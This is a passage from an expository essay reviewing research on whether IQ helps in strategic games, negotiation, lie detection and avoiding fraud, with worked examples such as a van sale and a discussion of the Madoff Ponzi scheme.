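Some students may also have misunderstood the guessing games. In an earlier draft, Georganas and colleagues reported changing the payoffs of one game so that a single choice was best whatever the opponent did, and very few players made it. Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford used similar games in 2006, with longer instructions and a test of whether players knew how to work out the best reply. In their data, 49% of choices exactly matched the prediction for some level, compared with 14% in the Ohio guessing games. Their players stayed at the same level from game to game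 42% of the time. Confusion about the rules could therefore have hidden some of the Ohio students' skill.

Playing well the first time may also take a different skill from playing well repeatedly. *Naivete and Sophistication in Initial and Repeated Play in Games* reports no evidence that people who are sophisticated in initial play are also sophisticated in repeated play. This fits the Arizona experiment, where high scorers started no better than anyone else but pulled ahead later.

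Chess players are an interesting test because they spend years thinking ahead against opponents. In the centipede game, two players alternate turns. On each turn, a player either takes the larger part of a growing pot, which ends the game, or passes. The player with the last turn does best by taking, so the other player should take one turn earlier, and the same argument applies back to the first turn. The first player should therefore take immediately, although both would earn much more by passing for a while.

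In 2009 Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that 69% of chess players at tournaments who moved first in the centipede game took at once rather than passing, and that every grandmaster did. But when Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff closely repeated the experiment in 2011, the figures were 4% for all the chess players and zero for grandmasters. These grandmasters could surely work backwards from the end of a game, but they may have expected their opponents to pass, which would have made passing the better move.

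Computer opponents can test reasoning without requiring players to predict another person. Giovanna Devetag and Massimo Warglien had 67 people play against a computer that always chose the equilibrium, so the players only had to solve the game. People with better short-term memory replied correctly more often, a link equivalent to a correlation of nearly 0.4. The sample is small, but one would expect abstract ability to help more when the opponent plays as game theory prescribes.

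### Cooperating with the same partner

In the games so far, players mostly gain at each other's expense, but in the prisoner's dilemma two players can both gain if they resist the temptation to cheat. In the invented example below, each decides whether to cooperate or cheat without knowing what the other will do.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | £3 each | You get nothing, partner gets £5 |
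| You cheat | You get £5, partner gets nothing | £1 each |

If they play only once, cheating pays better whatever the partner does, so two players who care only about their own money will get £1 each. Repeating the game changes this, because players then have to weigh a certain gain now against a larger loss later. Suppose that after each round there is a three in four chance of another, so the game lasts four rounds on average, and that a player who has been cheated never cooperates again. Two players who always cooperate can expect £12 each, while one who cheats at the start gets £5 and can then expect only £3 more. If the chance of another round is only one in four, cheating again pays better, with an expected £5.33 against £4.

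In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) formed groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise very similar, and had people play repeated games within their group. The more intelligent groups cooperated much more in the long run. The effect was strong in games where players had to give up a short-run gain to avoid a long-run loss. This is good evidence that intelligent people cooperate more with each other, but it doesn't show that an intelligent person gets more cooperation from everyone.

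*Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, a 2022 follow-up by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, reports an experiment in which players were told how intelligent their partners were. In the prisoner's dilemma, players then cooperated less, because more intelligent players trusted less intelligent partners less. The researchers also used a game in which both players gain by making the same choice but each prefers a different one, like friends who want to meet but would each rather not travel. When the difference in payoffs was small, knowing each other's scores made it harder to coordinate, because more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred. Their low opinion of a partner could therefore leave both of them with less money.

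In *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009) studied 1,066 trainees at an American trucking company, a group more like the general public. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, the first player decided whether to send $5 to the second player, who then decided how much to send back, from nothing to $5. The experimenters doubled everything sent. Each trainee made decisions for both roles and predicted what others would do.

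Of the trainees, 67% chose to send the $5, but on average they put the chance of someone doing so at only 50%. Those with higher IQs predicted more accurately, and the average estimate of that chance rose by almost 28% from the bottom of the IQ range to the top. They also predicted more accurately how much people would send back after receiving $5, an amount that averaged $3.73 before doubling. The results held after adjustment for education, income, personality and other characteristics.

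Greater trust is another possible explanation. The trainees as a whole were too pessimistic about whether others would send money, so anyone more trusting would have predicted better without knowing more about people. To rule this out, the trainees would also have had to play in a less generous group. The cleverest quarter underestimated how much people would send back after receiving nothing, and did so more than the others. They sent back little in that situation themselves, and may have assumed that others would do the same.

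Trainees with higher IQs also responded more strongly to how others treated them. When they received $5, they sent back more than other trainees, and when they received nothing, they sent back less. Someone interested only in money would keep everything in a single exchange, so higher-IQ trainees gave up more money to return a kindness. This doesn't fit the idea that clever people do well mainly by taking advantage of others.

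### Exploiting mistakes and sustaining cooperation

Clever players can earn more either by exploiting opponents' mistakes or by keeping up cooperation that benefits both sides. Gill and Prowse's experiment shows only the first, because the prize was fixed at $6 a round and one player could win more only if the others won less. In groups made up only of high scorers, all three players chose 0 in 29% of the last two rounds, compared with 13% in groups of low scorers. Both kinds of group still earned an average of $2 per player per round, so high scorers as a group gained no money from their greater skill when they played only each other.

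In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players who understand the value of future rounds can both earn more than two who don't, and neither needs the other to make a mistake. Clever players prefer a weak opponent when they want to exploit mistakes, but to cooperate they need a partner who also sees the long-run benefit.

Which of these applies depends on whether the two people expect to deal with each other again. The owner of a local garage has a reason to treat a regular customer fairly, and a customer who understands this can gain from staying loyal. A private seller will probably never see the buyer again, so the evidence from repeated cooperation gives little reason to expect a clever buyer to do well with him. The guessing game is the better comparison, and high scorers had a modest advantage in it.

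### What the games leave out

Buying a car is much messier than any of these games. The students in Arizona played anonymously on computers and communicated only through the numbers they chose, so nobody could claim to have another buyer, flatter an opponent or pretend to be offended. The players also knew what everyone would earn from each outcome, whereas the buyer has to guess the seller's lowest price. She also can't be sure when the negotiation is over, since the seller may ring the next day if she walks away.

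These differences could make IQ either more or less useful. Unclear rules give people more to work out, which should favour those who reason well. But in the Arizona experiment the high scorers had no advantage in the first round, and gained one only over several rounds, learning the exact result after each. A person who buys a used car every six or seven years gets very little of that practice.

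## Negotiation

Unlike players in the guessing games, people negotiating in person can ask questions, explain what they need and add something new to the deal. They can make the deal worth more to both sides as well as haggle over who gets what. Mental ability seems to help more with increasing the deal's value than with haggling.

### A worked example

Suppose a florist wants to sell his van to a baker. A dealer has offered him $6,000, so that is his reservation value, the worst terms he would accept. The baker's reservation value is $8,000, because she could buy a similar van elsewhere for that. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and they have $2,000 to divide. At $7,000 each gains $1,000, while at $7,500 he gains $1,500 and she gains $500. Haggling over the price is claiming value, since each extra dollar for one side comes from the other.

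The baker's old van has broken down, and getting the florist's van this week would save her $600 in hire charges. The florist still has deliveries to make, so handing it over early would cost him $200. An early handover would create value, meaning that the two of them would be $400 better off in total, whatever the price of the van.

| Deal | Florist gains | Baker gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
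| $7,000, van next week | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| $7,500, van next week | $1,500 | $500 | $2,000 |
| $7,000, van this week | $800 | $1,600 | $2,400 |
| $7,200, van this week | $1,000 | $1,400 | $2,400 |
| $7,400, van this week | $1,200 | $1,200 | $2,400 |

The person who creates value may not get any of it. If the florist notices that the baker is worried about the coming week and offers early delivery for an extra $200, he only covers his costs and she keeps the whole $400 gain. He has to charge more than $200 to gain anything from noticing.

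Many people never discuss delivery, because they assume that whatever helps the other side must hurt them. *The Effectiveness of Negotiation Training* (Movius, 2008) lists this "fixed-pie" assumption among negotiators' common errors, along with anchoring, in which the first number mentioned pulls later judgements towards it.

Suppose the baker plans to open at $5,500, but the florist speaks first and asks for $8,500. If she keeps to her plan and they meet halfway, the price is $7,000. If his figure makes her think $5,500 would be insulting and she offers $6,500 instead, halfway is $7,500. The anchor has cost her $500, although the van and both reservation values haven't changed. Anchoring matters for claiming value but not for creating it, because it doesn't change the total value the two of them share.

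### How researchers came to think that individuals hardly matter

For decades, most researchers doubted the common belief that some negotiators are much better than others. In 1975 Jeffrey Rubin and Bert Brown reviewed hundreds of experiments and found few consistent results. Barry and Friedman (1998) give examples of the conflicting findings in *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation*. Of 16 experiments on authoritarian attitudes, nine found a link with how people bargained and seven found none. One later study reported that manipulative people got better results than others, and another reported the opposite. By 1990 Leigh Thompson had concluded that individual differences seemed to play only a minimal role.

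Small studies of a modest effect can be expected to produce mixed results. If the true correlation between a trait and bargaining results is 0.2, a study of 40 people has only about a 23% chance of finding a statistically significant link. Most such studies will therefore find no significant link, and a reviewer who counts the results may conclude that the trait doesn't matter. That conclusion also discouraged further studies, so little evidence accumulated.

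Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013), in *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, avoided this mistake with a meta-analysis of four outcomes: the negotiator's own economic gain, the joint gain, the negotiator's satisfaction and the counterpart's satisfaction. Cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and many personality traits each predicted at least one of these outcomes. Among the "Big Five" traits, the broad dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality, only conscientiousness did not. The effects were stronger in field data than in the laboratory. They concluded that the old consensus was wrong.

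They had good grounds for rejecting the claim that individual differences are irrelevant, but the differences may not be large. Eight years later Elfenbein (2021), in *Individual differences in negotiation*, still described the empirical results as relatively weak. She argued that researchers had paid too little attention to the pair, since each negotiator's traits also affect what the other does. In an earlier review with the same main title, she reported that cognitive intelligence and creativity consistently help people reach win-win agreements. This finding concerns creating value, and it is consistent with the most informative single paper on the subject.

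### Ability in price-only and multi-issue bargaining

Barry and Friedman ran two experiments with graduate management students and measured general mental ability by scores on the GMAT, the business school admissions test.

In one study, 184 pairs negotiated the unit price of an industrial commodity. The experimenters told sellers to accept no less than $10 and buyers to pay no more than $35, so each pair had $25 to divide. Ability made almost no difference to how much negotiators gained, with a correlation of 0.09 for buyers and 0.02 for sellers. Of two buyers picked at random, the one with the higher ability score would get the better price about 53% of the time. Abler students were also no better at resisting an anchor, as measured by how far their counteroffer was from the other side's first offer.

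Opening offers, by contrast, mattered a great deal. Among sellers, the midpoint between the two opening offers and the seller's agreeableness together accounted for 59% of the variance in gains, nearly all of it from the midpoint. Students who said they had aimed for a better price tended to get one, with correlations of about 0.6 in both roles. But the experimenters asked about these aims only afterwards, and people who had done well may have remembered aiming higher than they had.

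Personality mattered somewhat more than ability in this price-only task. Extraverted buyers gained less (r = -0.26), apparently because the seller's first offer influenced them more. Barry and Friedman also looked at 34 pairs in which an extravert faced an introvert. The average price was $18.01 when the extravert was selling and $23.07 when the extravert was buying. The middle of the range was $22.50, so extraverts did badly as sellers and slightly worse than an even split as buyers. Agreeable students were also more easily anchored, mainly if they had low aims. According to the Program on Negotiation's *How Much Does Personality in Negotiation Matter?*, most studies find that agreeable people do slightly worse in this kind of bargaining, but no worse when the parties can create value.

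The other experiment was much more open-ended. A developer and a large store had to agree on a clause about how freely the store could use or sublet its space in a new shopping mall. They had to write the clause themselves, without a list of options. Of 49 pairs, 43 reached agreement. Two trained coders rated how good each agreement was for the developer and for the store, and how well it combined both sides' interests.

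Ability helped here. In the 38 pairs with full data, the pair's combined ability score correlated at 0.40 with the total value of the deal and at 0.50 with how well the deal combined the two sides' interests. These estimates are rough because there were so few pairs, and the true value of the second correlation could be from about 0.2 to 0.7. On a scale from 2 to 14, the total value averaged 8.9 when both negotiators scored in the upper half, 8.0 when one did and 7.5 when neither did.

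The more able negotiators did not keep the extra value. The developer's ability correlated 0.50 with how good the deal was for the store and -0.26 with how good it was for the developer, though the second correlation could be due to chance. The store negotiator's ability had no clear effect on how either side did. Barry and Friedman suggest that clever negotiators understood what the other side needed and could provide it cheaply, but could not get more for themselves in return. In the van example, this would be like the florist thinking of early delivery but not raising his price enough.

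Only one side benefited in this way, and the clause happened to be about the store's freedom to use its own space. A developer who understood the store's needs could easily be generous about that. In a deal where the developer had more to gain, a clever store negotiator might have been the generous one. This single case shows that clever people sometimes give away the value they create, but not whether they generally do.

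The contrast between the two experiments fits a prediction that Smithey Fulmer and Barry later developed in *The Smart Negotiator* (2004). They argued that intelligence affects how negotiators acquire information, make decisions and choose tactics. A negotiator who already knows her limit and has only a price to discuss needs little new information. Barry and Friedman make a similar point about their own price-only task, comparing it to buying a used car, which they regard as mostly a matter of nerve and tactics. That comparison leaves out valuing the car, which the experimenters had done for their students by giving them a limit.

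One able negotiator may not be enough when the two sides find each other hard to understand. Imai and Gelfand (2010) studied transcripts of 124 American and East Asian negotiators who had earlier completed a measure of cultural intelligence, or how well people deal with those from other cultures. Cultural intelligence predicted how much the two sides built on each other's information, and through that their joint profit, even after allowing for cognitive ability and emotional intelligence. But the exchange of information depended more on the lower-scoring partner than on the higher-scoring one.

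### Emotion recognition and the other side's gain

Schlegel, Mehu and colleagues (2017), in *Sense and sensibility*, tested both the reasoning and the emotional skills of each negotiator. They put 130 people, mostly students in Switzerland, into pairs, with one person playing a recruiter and the other a job candidate. Each pair had 30 minutes to settle eight issues, including salary, holidays and moving expenses.

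Each side had a private list of the points each option was worth. On two issues, such as the price of the van, one side's gain was an equal loss for the other. On two more, both sides wanted the same thing. The remaining four, such as early delivery, mattered more to one side than to the other, so the pair could gain by trading them. The best possible deals were worth 13,200 points in total, and the average pair reached 9,450, or 72% of that.

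Before the negotiation, participants took a test in which they watched 83 short clips of actors and named the emotion in each. They also took the MSCEIT, the broader test of emotional intelligence, and a 20-minute reasoning test.

Reasoning scores did not predict anyone's points. Recruiters who were better at recognising emotions reached deals with higher joint gains, but the extra points went to the candidate. Candidates with higher MSCEIT scores tended to have recruiters who gained more, though this result was borderline. People who were good at recognising emotions also described themselves as more cooperative, and their partners tended to find them more cooperative and likeable.

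These findings are easy to overstate. The simple correlations between emotion recognition and points were only about 0.1 for both own and joint gains, and neither was statistically significant. The stronger results come from models that treat recruiters and candidates separately and account for gender. The models of individual outcomes include 36 estimates for emotion recognition, and six are significant. Chance alone would produce about two, so some of the six are probably real, but it is hard to know which.

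The evidence that emotion recognition matters more than reasoning is also weaker than it seems. The recruiter's emotion recognition had an estimated standardised effect of 0.31 on joint gains, compared with 0.21 for the recruiter's reasoning. Only the larger effect was significant, but 64 pairs are too few to show that the two effects differ. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was somewhat too small to detect effects below 0.25.

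They also note that four earlier studies, including Barry and Friedman's, all found a small positive link between general mental ability and joint gains. The results may differ because people have less chance to invent a solution when choosing from a fixed list of issues and options than when negotiating an open clause about a shopping mall. Another possible reason is that participants negotiated only once, whereas those in one of the earlier studies had several rounds with different partners and could learn from them, as the high scorers in the guessing game did.

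The table compares simple correlations from the two papers. A positive figure in the last column means that partners rated high scorers as more cooperative and likeable.

| Trait and task | Own gain | Joint gain | Partner's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ability, price only (Barry and Friedman) | 0.09 buyers, 0.02 sellers | Fixed | Not measured |
| Mental ability, mall clause (Barry and Friedman) | 0.07 stores, -0.26 developers | 0.40 for the pair's combined ability | Not measured |
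| Mental ability, job contract (Schlegel and colleagues) | 0.02 | -0.01 | 0.17 |
| Emotion recognition, job contract | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Broad emotional intelligence, job contract | -0.09 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Extraversion, price only | -0.26 buyers, -0.11 sellers | Fixed | Not measured |
| Agreeableness, price only | -0.07 buyers, -0.06 sellers | Fixed | Not measured |

Of these figures, only the 0.40, the 0.22 and the -0.26 for extraverted buyers are statistically significant. None of the links between either kind of intelligence and a negotiator's own gain is clearly different from zero.

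### How reading people well can leave you no richer

Someone can read an opponent well and not profit from it, partly because knowing what the other side wants makes it easier to help them as well as to exploit them. If the florist sees that the baker is desperate for a van this week, he can give her early delivery at cost or charge her $550 for it. Schlegel and colleagues think that people who are good at reading others also tend to care more about them, and so give away more of the value they create.

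The setting may have encouraged this. Schlegel and colleagues presented the task as important for everyday life. In a 2007 study that Hillary Anger Elfenbein and colleagues ran in a management class, people who recognised emotions better gained slightly more for themselves, though the result was borderline. Business students who know their classmates will hear how they did may be keener to win.

Reading emotions well could even be a disadvantage against someone who displays them on purpose. Sudeep Sharma, who was first author on the 2013 meta-analysis, later pooled studies of emotion in negotiation for his dissertation. He found that negotiators who express anger get more concessions and better results for themselves, but their counterparts trust them less and are less willing to work with them again. A show of anger can only win a concession from someone who notices it, so a buyer who quickly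 sees irritation in a seller's face might give way sooner than one who misses it. The experiments didn't test this directly, but it is a reason not to assume that people who read emotions well are hard to manipulate.

Money from a single deal is also an incomplete measure of success. A recruiter who leaves a new employee pleased with the contract may get better work from them for years. The likeable negotiators in Switzerland might have come out ahead if they had negotiated with the same people again, but goodwill brings no such benefit in a one-off sale between strangers.

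### Some negotiators are consistently better

Measured traits explain little of why some people get better deals than others, but the measures may have missed a real skill. A round-robin study, in which everyone in a small group negotiates with everyone else, can test for such a skill without measuring any traits. If some people keep doing well whoever they face, something about them must carry over from one deal to the next.

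*In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?*, a summary from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes a 2008 study by Elfenbein and colleagues in which nearly 150 MBA students negotiated in groups of four or five. Each pair had a different exercise, such as a merger or a car purchase. Consistent differences between people accounted for 46% of the variation in results.

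This is a large share, but it leaves plenty of room for upsets. Even if all of the 46% reflected a negotiator's own performance and none of it reflected how partners responded, a person's results in any two negotiations would correlate at about 0.46. Of two students, the one who did better in one negotiation would then do better in the next about 65% of the time. Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues, in *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, point out that people may also be particularly well or badly suited to a given counterpart.

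People's behaviour seems to be consistent too. In *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners*, a later round-robin study with groups of four, researchers coded a wide range of negotiators' behaviour. Individuals behaved much the same way with different partners and, to a moderate extent, drew similar behaviour from them.

The 2008 study also measured intelligence, creativity, personality, style of handling conflict, beliefs about negotiation and visible characteristics such as age and attractiveness. Few of these were reliably linked to how well people did, and the main exceptions were attitudes. The Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Management and Negotiation* reports that people who came with a positive attitude and high expectations tended to perform well.

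Some people are clearly better negotiators than others, and IQ is not the main reason. If mental ability correlates at 0.1 with the result of a single deal, it accounts for only about a fiftieth as much of the variance as the consistent differences between negotiators do. The rest might be a bargaining skill that no test has measured, or a mixture of ambition, nerve, experience and how intimidating somebody looks. The round-robin method can't separate these.

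Attitudes are also hard to interpret, because success can cause them. A student who has always got good prices will be comfortable haggling and will expect to do well. Her confidence would then predict her next result even if it had no effect on that result.

### Students, low stakes and few lies

Nearly all of this evidence comes from students, so range restriction is a concern. Barry and Friedman's students averaged about 600 on the GMAT, compared with about 500 for all test takers. If ability varied twice as much in the general population as among these students, the standard correction would raise the correlation between ability and individual gain from 0.09 to about 0.18 for buyers, and from 0.02 to 0.04 for sellers. Range restriction could therefore be hiding a modest link for buyers, but it is unlikely to explain the near-zero correlation for sellers. Schlegel and colleagues doubt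 that it explains their result either, because scores varied more on their reasoning test than on their emotional tests.

The stakes were also low. In Barry and Friedman's price-only task, the result counted towards a small part of a course grade. The Swiss participants earned between 9 and 32 francs from the negotiation, on top of 60 for taking part. In a 2011 study of emotional intelligence, Dejun Kong and colleagues found that people who understood emotions better reached higher joint gains, but only when their pay depended on the result. Without money at stake, such people may have put more effort into getting on with their partner.

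The tasks may also be too structured. Jang, Bottom and Elfenbein argue in *From Preparation to Performance* that earlier studies found no benefit from conscientiousness because the samples were small and highly structured exercises gave people little to prepare. In a complex simulation that required a lot of planning, they found that conscientious people planned more and claimed more value. Structured exercises could similarly hide some of the effect of intelligence, since the instructions already contain much of the analysis.

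These experiments barely tested deceit, which is their most serious gap as evidence on street smarts. A student playing the florist could pretend that his lowest price was $7,500 or invent another buyer. But the experimenters wrote both sides' instructions, and the van had no hidden fault, so a buyer who trusted the seller's description of it ran little risk. The experiments are therefore good evidence on trading concessions and fair evidence on keeping to a limit under pressure. They provide little evidence on spotting lies, where a credulous buyer can lose far more than by opening too high.

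Field studies could fill some of these gaps, and the 2013 meta-analysis suggests that they would find stronger effects. But Sharma, Elfenbein and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Negotiation Performance from Personality Traits*, note that such studies are rare.

### What practice and training can do

Elfenbein's earlier review concludes from research on attitudes that the best predictors of performance, positive expectations and comfort with negotiating, are also the easiest to change. This is encouraging for people who are anxious about negotiating only if confidence leads to good deals, rather than just following from them.

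Experiments are a better guide, and one suggests that a little preparation can help negotiators claim value. In *Using Self-regulation to Successfully Overcome the Negotiation Disadvantage of Low Power*, 63 pairs negotiated, with one person in each pair in a weaker position. Weaker negotiators who had no special instruction finished an average of 8.2 points behind. Those given a goal finished 1.2 points ahead and those with a plan finished 4.4 ahead, though neither lead was statistically significant and the difference between the two could also be chance. The evidence that both groups did better than the uninstructed negotiators is much clearer, and it fits the strong link between aims and gains in Barry and Friedman's price-only task. The experiment doesn't show that the benefit would last until the next negotiation.

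Courses usually aim for more than that. They teach people to look for trades, prepare an opening offer and recognise errors such as the fixed-pie assumption. It is hard to know how well they work, partly because scholars have no generally accepted way of evaluating a negotiator's performance, which makes it difficult to compare teaching methods (Smolinski, 2023, *In Search of Master Negotiators*).

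Whether people apply a negotiating strategy depends heavily on how they study examples of it. In 1999 Jeffrey Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Dedre Gentner gave management students two cases that illustrated the same strategy. Students who compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy in a later face-to-face negotiation as those who read them separately. This supports the usual advice on teaching for transfer. But the negotiation took place soon after the lesson and in a similar setting, so this is fairly near transfer.

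A class can also provide the feedback that real sellers withhold. After the exercise, the teacher can reveal both reservation values, and a student who paid $7,900 learns that the seller would have accepted $6,100.

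## Being deceived

The buyer's fifth task is to spot lies, which the negotiation experiments barely tested. Psychologists usually study this by having some people lie and others tell the truth, often on video, and asking strangers who is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 reports of such experiments, in which 4,435 people tried to convince 24,483 judges. The judges, who had no training or equipment and saw or heard each speaker only briefly, were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, because they leaned towards believing people.

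People were better at judging lies they could hear than lies they could only see. Speakers with a strong motive to be believed also seemed less honest. An honest seller who badly needs the money may therefore seem less honest than a dishonest one who doesn't.

### What an impression is worth

Suppose the buyer first thinks there is a 30% chance that the seller is lying about the gearbox. If she is as accurate as Bond and DePaulo's judges, watching him will hardly change her estimate. The table compares her impression with an inspection by a hypothetical mechanic who detects 80% of faulty gearboxes and wrongly calls 10% of sound ones faulty.

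| What she learns | Chance that he is lying |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% |
| He seems to be lying | 34% |
| He seems honest | 27% |
| The mechanic finds a fault | 77% |
| The mechanic finds no fault | 9% |

People judge lies badly mainly because all the signs of lying are weak. In 2003 Bella DePaulo and colleagues pooled research on 158 possible signs, and most had no link with lying. Watching for the wrong signs is a smaller problem. According to Levine (2018), people everywhere believe that liars avoid eye contact and act nervous. But Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond found in *Why do lie-catchers fail* (2011) that judges mostly respond to broader impressions, such as whether a speaker seems competent, and that these do differ a little between liars and honest people.

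### Why intelligence adds so little

People differ very little in their ability to detect lies, so IQ can't predict much difference between them. In 2008 Bond and DePaulo analysed 247 samples of people judging whether others were lying, and separated real differences in ability from luck. With luck removed, the standard deviation in the percentage of lies detected was less than one percentage point. Even if IQ accounted for all of that variation, a buyer with an IQ of 130 would catch at most two more lies in every hundred than a buyer with an IQ of 100. The best judges in these samples did no better than the luckiest guessers would have done.

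In *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018) tried to bring out individual differences in lie detection by using speech the listeners couldn't understand. They had 123 students in Sydney who didn't understand German judge whether the speakers in 12 German recordings were lying. The students were right 45.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 14.7 points. Luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 14 if all the students had been equally skilled.

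The students also took tests of reasoning, vocabulary, hearing and emotion recognition, and none of the scores predicted accuracy after Law and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. This null result is weak evidence about IQ by itself, because the accuracy scores had a reliability of only 0.15, so a true correlation of 0.3 would have shown up as about 0.1. The lack of stable differences between judges is better evidence.

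The speakers, by contrast, differed widely in how easy they were to judge, so whether a lie works depends much more on the speaker than on the listener. In a second study with 117 German judges, about 90% judged the easiest recording correctly and only 18% the hardest. Bond and DePaulo's 2008 analysis likewise found that the speaker's credibility affected the outcome more than anything else did.

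Some psychologists think laboratory experiments underestimate how well people detect lies. *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All* (ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney, 2016) argues that people react unconsciously to lies, and that they judge more accurately when a mistake would be dangerous or when calling someone a liar would have few consequences for them. Someone buying a car from a stranger meets the last condition, though an unconscious reaction is of little use to a buyer who doesn't act on it. However, in 2015 Volker Franz and Ulrike von Luxburg reanalysed an earlier experiment on unconscious detection and found that the indirect measures distinguished liars from honest people no better than direct judgements did.

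Checking what someone says is a better way to detect lies than watching him say it. Law and colleagues cite research in which analysing the content of statements raised accuracy to 71%. Interviewers can also hold back what they know. If the buyer has seen a garage invoice for gearbox repairs, she should ask about the car's history before she mentions the invoice, because a seller who doesn't know she has it may contradict it. In 2002 Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked students how they had uncovered a lie. Most had relied on physical evidence or what other people told them, and many had found out long afterwards.

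Intelligence could well help with this kind of checking, because the buyer has to notice which claims she can test and work out what else would be true if the seller were lying. But the hard part is often getting accurate information, which people doing Wason's task could read off the cards.

### Who falls for fraud

Fraud victims often have days or weeks to check a story, so lie-detection experiments are a poor guide to who loses money. Surveys of older people suggest that lower cognitive ability is a risk. In 2014 Bryan James, Patricia Boyle and David Bennett reported on 639 older Americans without dementia, who answered questions about habits such as staying on the phone with telemarketers. Those who were older, or who scored lower on cognitive tests or on financial and health literacy, reported riskier habits. In 2017 Rebecca Judges and colleagues surveyed 151 Canadians aged 60 to 90.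 Fraud victims reported more problems with memory and thinking than the others but were no more trusting. This result is harder to interpret, because losing money to a swindler could make people doubt their memory.

Lei Yu and colleagues reported a more realistic test in 2023. They contacted 644 older people by letter, email and telephone, posing as an invented government agency. About one in six engaged with the agency without expressing any doubt, and these people had scored lowest on a measure of scam awareness.

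Old age is not a simple risk factor, however. Among Americans who report fraud to the Federal Trade Commission, people in their twenties are more likely than people in their seventies to say they lost money. The older victims typically lose more, partly because they have more money.

American surveys have found that victims of investment fraud tend to be men with above-average education and income, while victims of lottery scams tend to have less of both. In a 2006 study for an investor education foundation, investment fraud victims scored higher than non-victims on questions about finance.

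This could happen even if knowing about finance doesn't make people gullible, because fraudsters look for people with money to invest, and such people usually know more about investing. Suppose fraudsters approach 20% of people who know a lot about finance and 5% of people who know little. If 10% of the knowledgeable people they approach hand over money, and 20% of the others do, then 2% of all knowledgeable people become victims, compared with 1% of the rest, even though knowledge halves the risk for those approached. To find out whether knowledge protects people, researchers would have to compare people with different levels of knowledge who received similar offers.

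The closest evidence is mixed. Christian Engels, Kamlesh Kumar and Dennis Philip reported in 2020 that people with more financial knowledge were somewhat more likely to detect fraud, with one standard deviation more knowledge raising the chance by about three percentage points. But in a 2009 report for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, psychologists at the University of Exeter found that victims reported putting more thought into scam offers than non-victims did. Most non-victims had probably thrown the letter away. The Exeter group also suspected that knowing something about the subject of a scam can make people overconfident.

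### The gullibility expert and Bernard Madoff

In *Fooled by Ponzi (and Madoff)*, the psychologist Stephen Greenspan describes how he lost a good part of his retirement savings shortly after publishing a book on gullibility. Bernard Madoff, who defrauded him, was a respected fund manager and former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange. In December 2008 Madoff admitted to running a Ponzi scheme, in which the organiser pays earlier investors with money from new ones. He estimated that it had cost investors at least $50 billion.

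Greenspan explains gullible acts by four factors, and finds all of them in his own case:

- Situation. While visiting his sister in Florida he met a financial adviser, a friend of hers, who had put all his own money into the fund. Greenspan later met other investors who had done well for years. He invested through a fund belonging to a large insurance company, and isn't sure that anyone mentioned Madoff's name.
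- Cognition. He knew very little about finance and was too lazy to learn. Instead he relied on advisers who seemed to know more, which had worked for him before.
- Personality. He describes himself as trusting, sometimes impulsive, and reluctant to say no to a salesman who had given him an hour or two.
- Emotion. He wanted a secure retirement more than he wanted to get rich, and Madoff's modest, steady returns seemed to promise one.

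A friend in Colorado who understood finance warned him against the investment. Greenspan put this down to the friend's habitual cynicism.

Greenspan's case illustrates his theory but doesn't test it, because he was explaining his own mistake with four factors he had already proposed. David Dunning, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, puts more weight on self-deception. According to the Association for Psychological Science, he thinks that to fall for someone else's deception, you have to believe that you are a good judge of character and know the situation.

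Neither explanation requires Greenspan to have misread anybody. The adviser was sincere and lost his own money too, so perfect lie detection would have confirmed that he believed what he said. The satisfied investors were also honest about their profits, because a Ponzi scheme pays out until it collapses.

Abstract reasoning did expose the fraud. From 2000 the analyst Harry Markopolos repeatedly warned the American financial regulator that Madoff's results were impossible, partly because his claimed strategy would have required more options contracts than existed. Newspapers had caught Charles Ponzi, who gave the scheme its name, in a similar way in 1920. He claimed to trade in postal reply coupons, but far too few were in circulation. Both checks needed only simple arithmetic, but almost nobody with money in the schemes did them.

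### Intelligence and rationality

Keith Stanovich, who showed with Richard West that ability matters less on the card task when the rule concerns a duty, explains such failures by distinguishing intelligence from rationality. People taking an IQ test know that there is a problem to solve and that they should try hard, so the test measures how well they can reason when they set out to. Rationality also requires noticing that a situation calls for careful thought, wanting to know the answer even if it is unwelcome, and knowing the relevant methods, such as how to use probabilities. Greenspan could surely have followed an argument about options contracts, but he never looked for one.

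Rational thinking and cognitive ability overlap a good deal. In 2016 Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak published a long test of rational thinking, and its total score correlated at about 0.7 with cognitive ability. Critics can reasonably say that the test measures much the same thing as g. But the overlap varies between kinds of error. Stanovich and West reported in 2008 that students with higher SAT scores were about as prone as others to several well-known biases, including anchoring. Barry and Friedman likewise found that abler negotiators were no better at resisting an opening offer.

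The clearest exception to the overlap is myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in a way that favours what one already believes or wants. In one experiment, Stanovich and West told American students about a car that was eight times as likely as an ordinary family car to kill people in the other vehicle in a crash. Of the students told that the car was German, 78% wanted to ban it from American roads. Of those told that it was an American car on German roads, 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students with high SAT scores showed this bias as much as the others.

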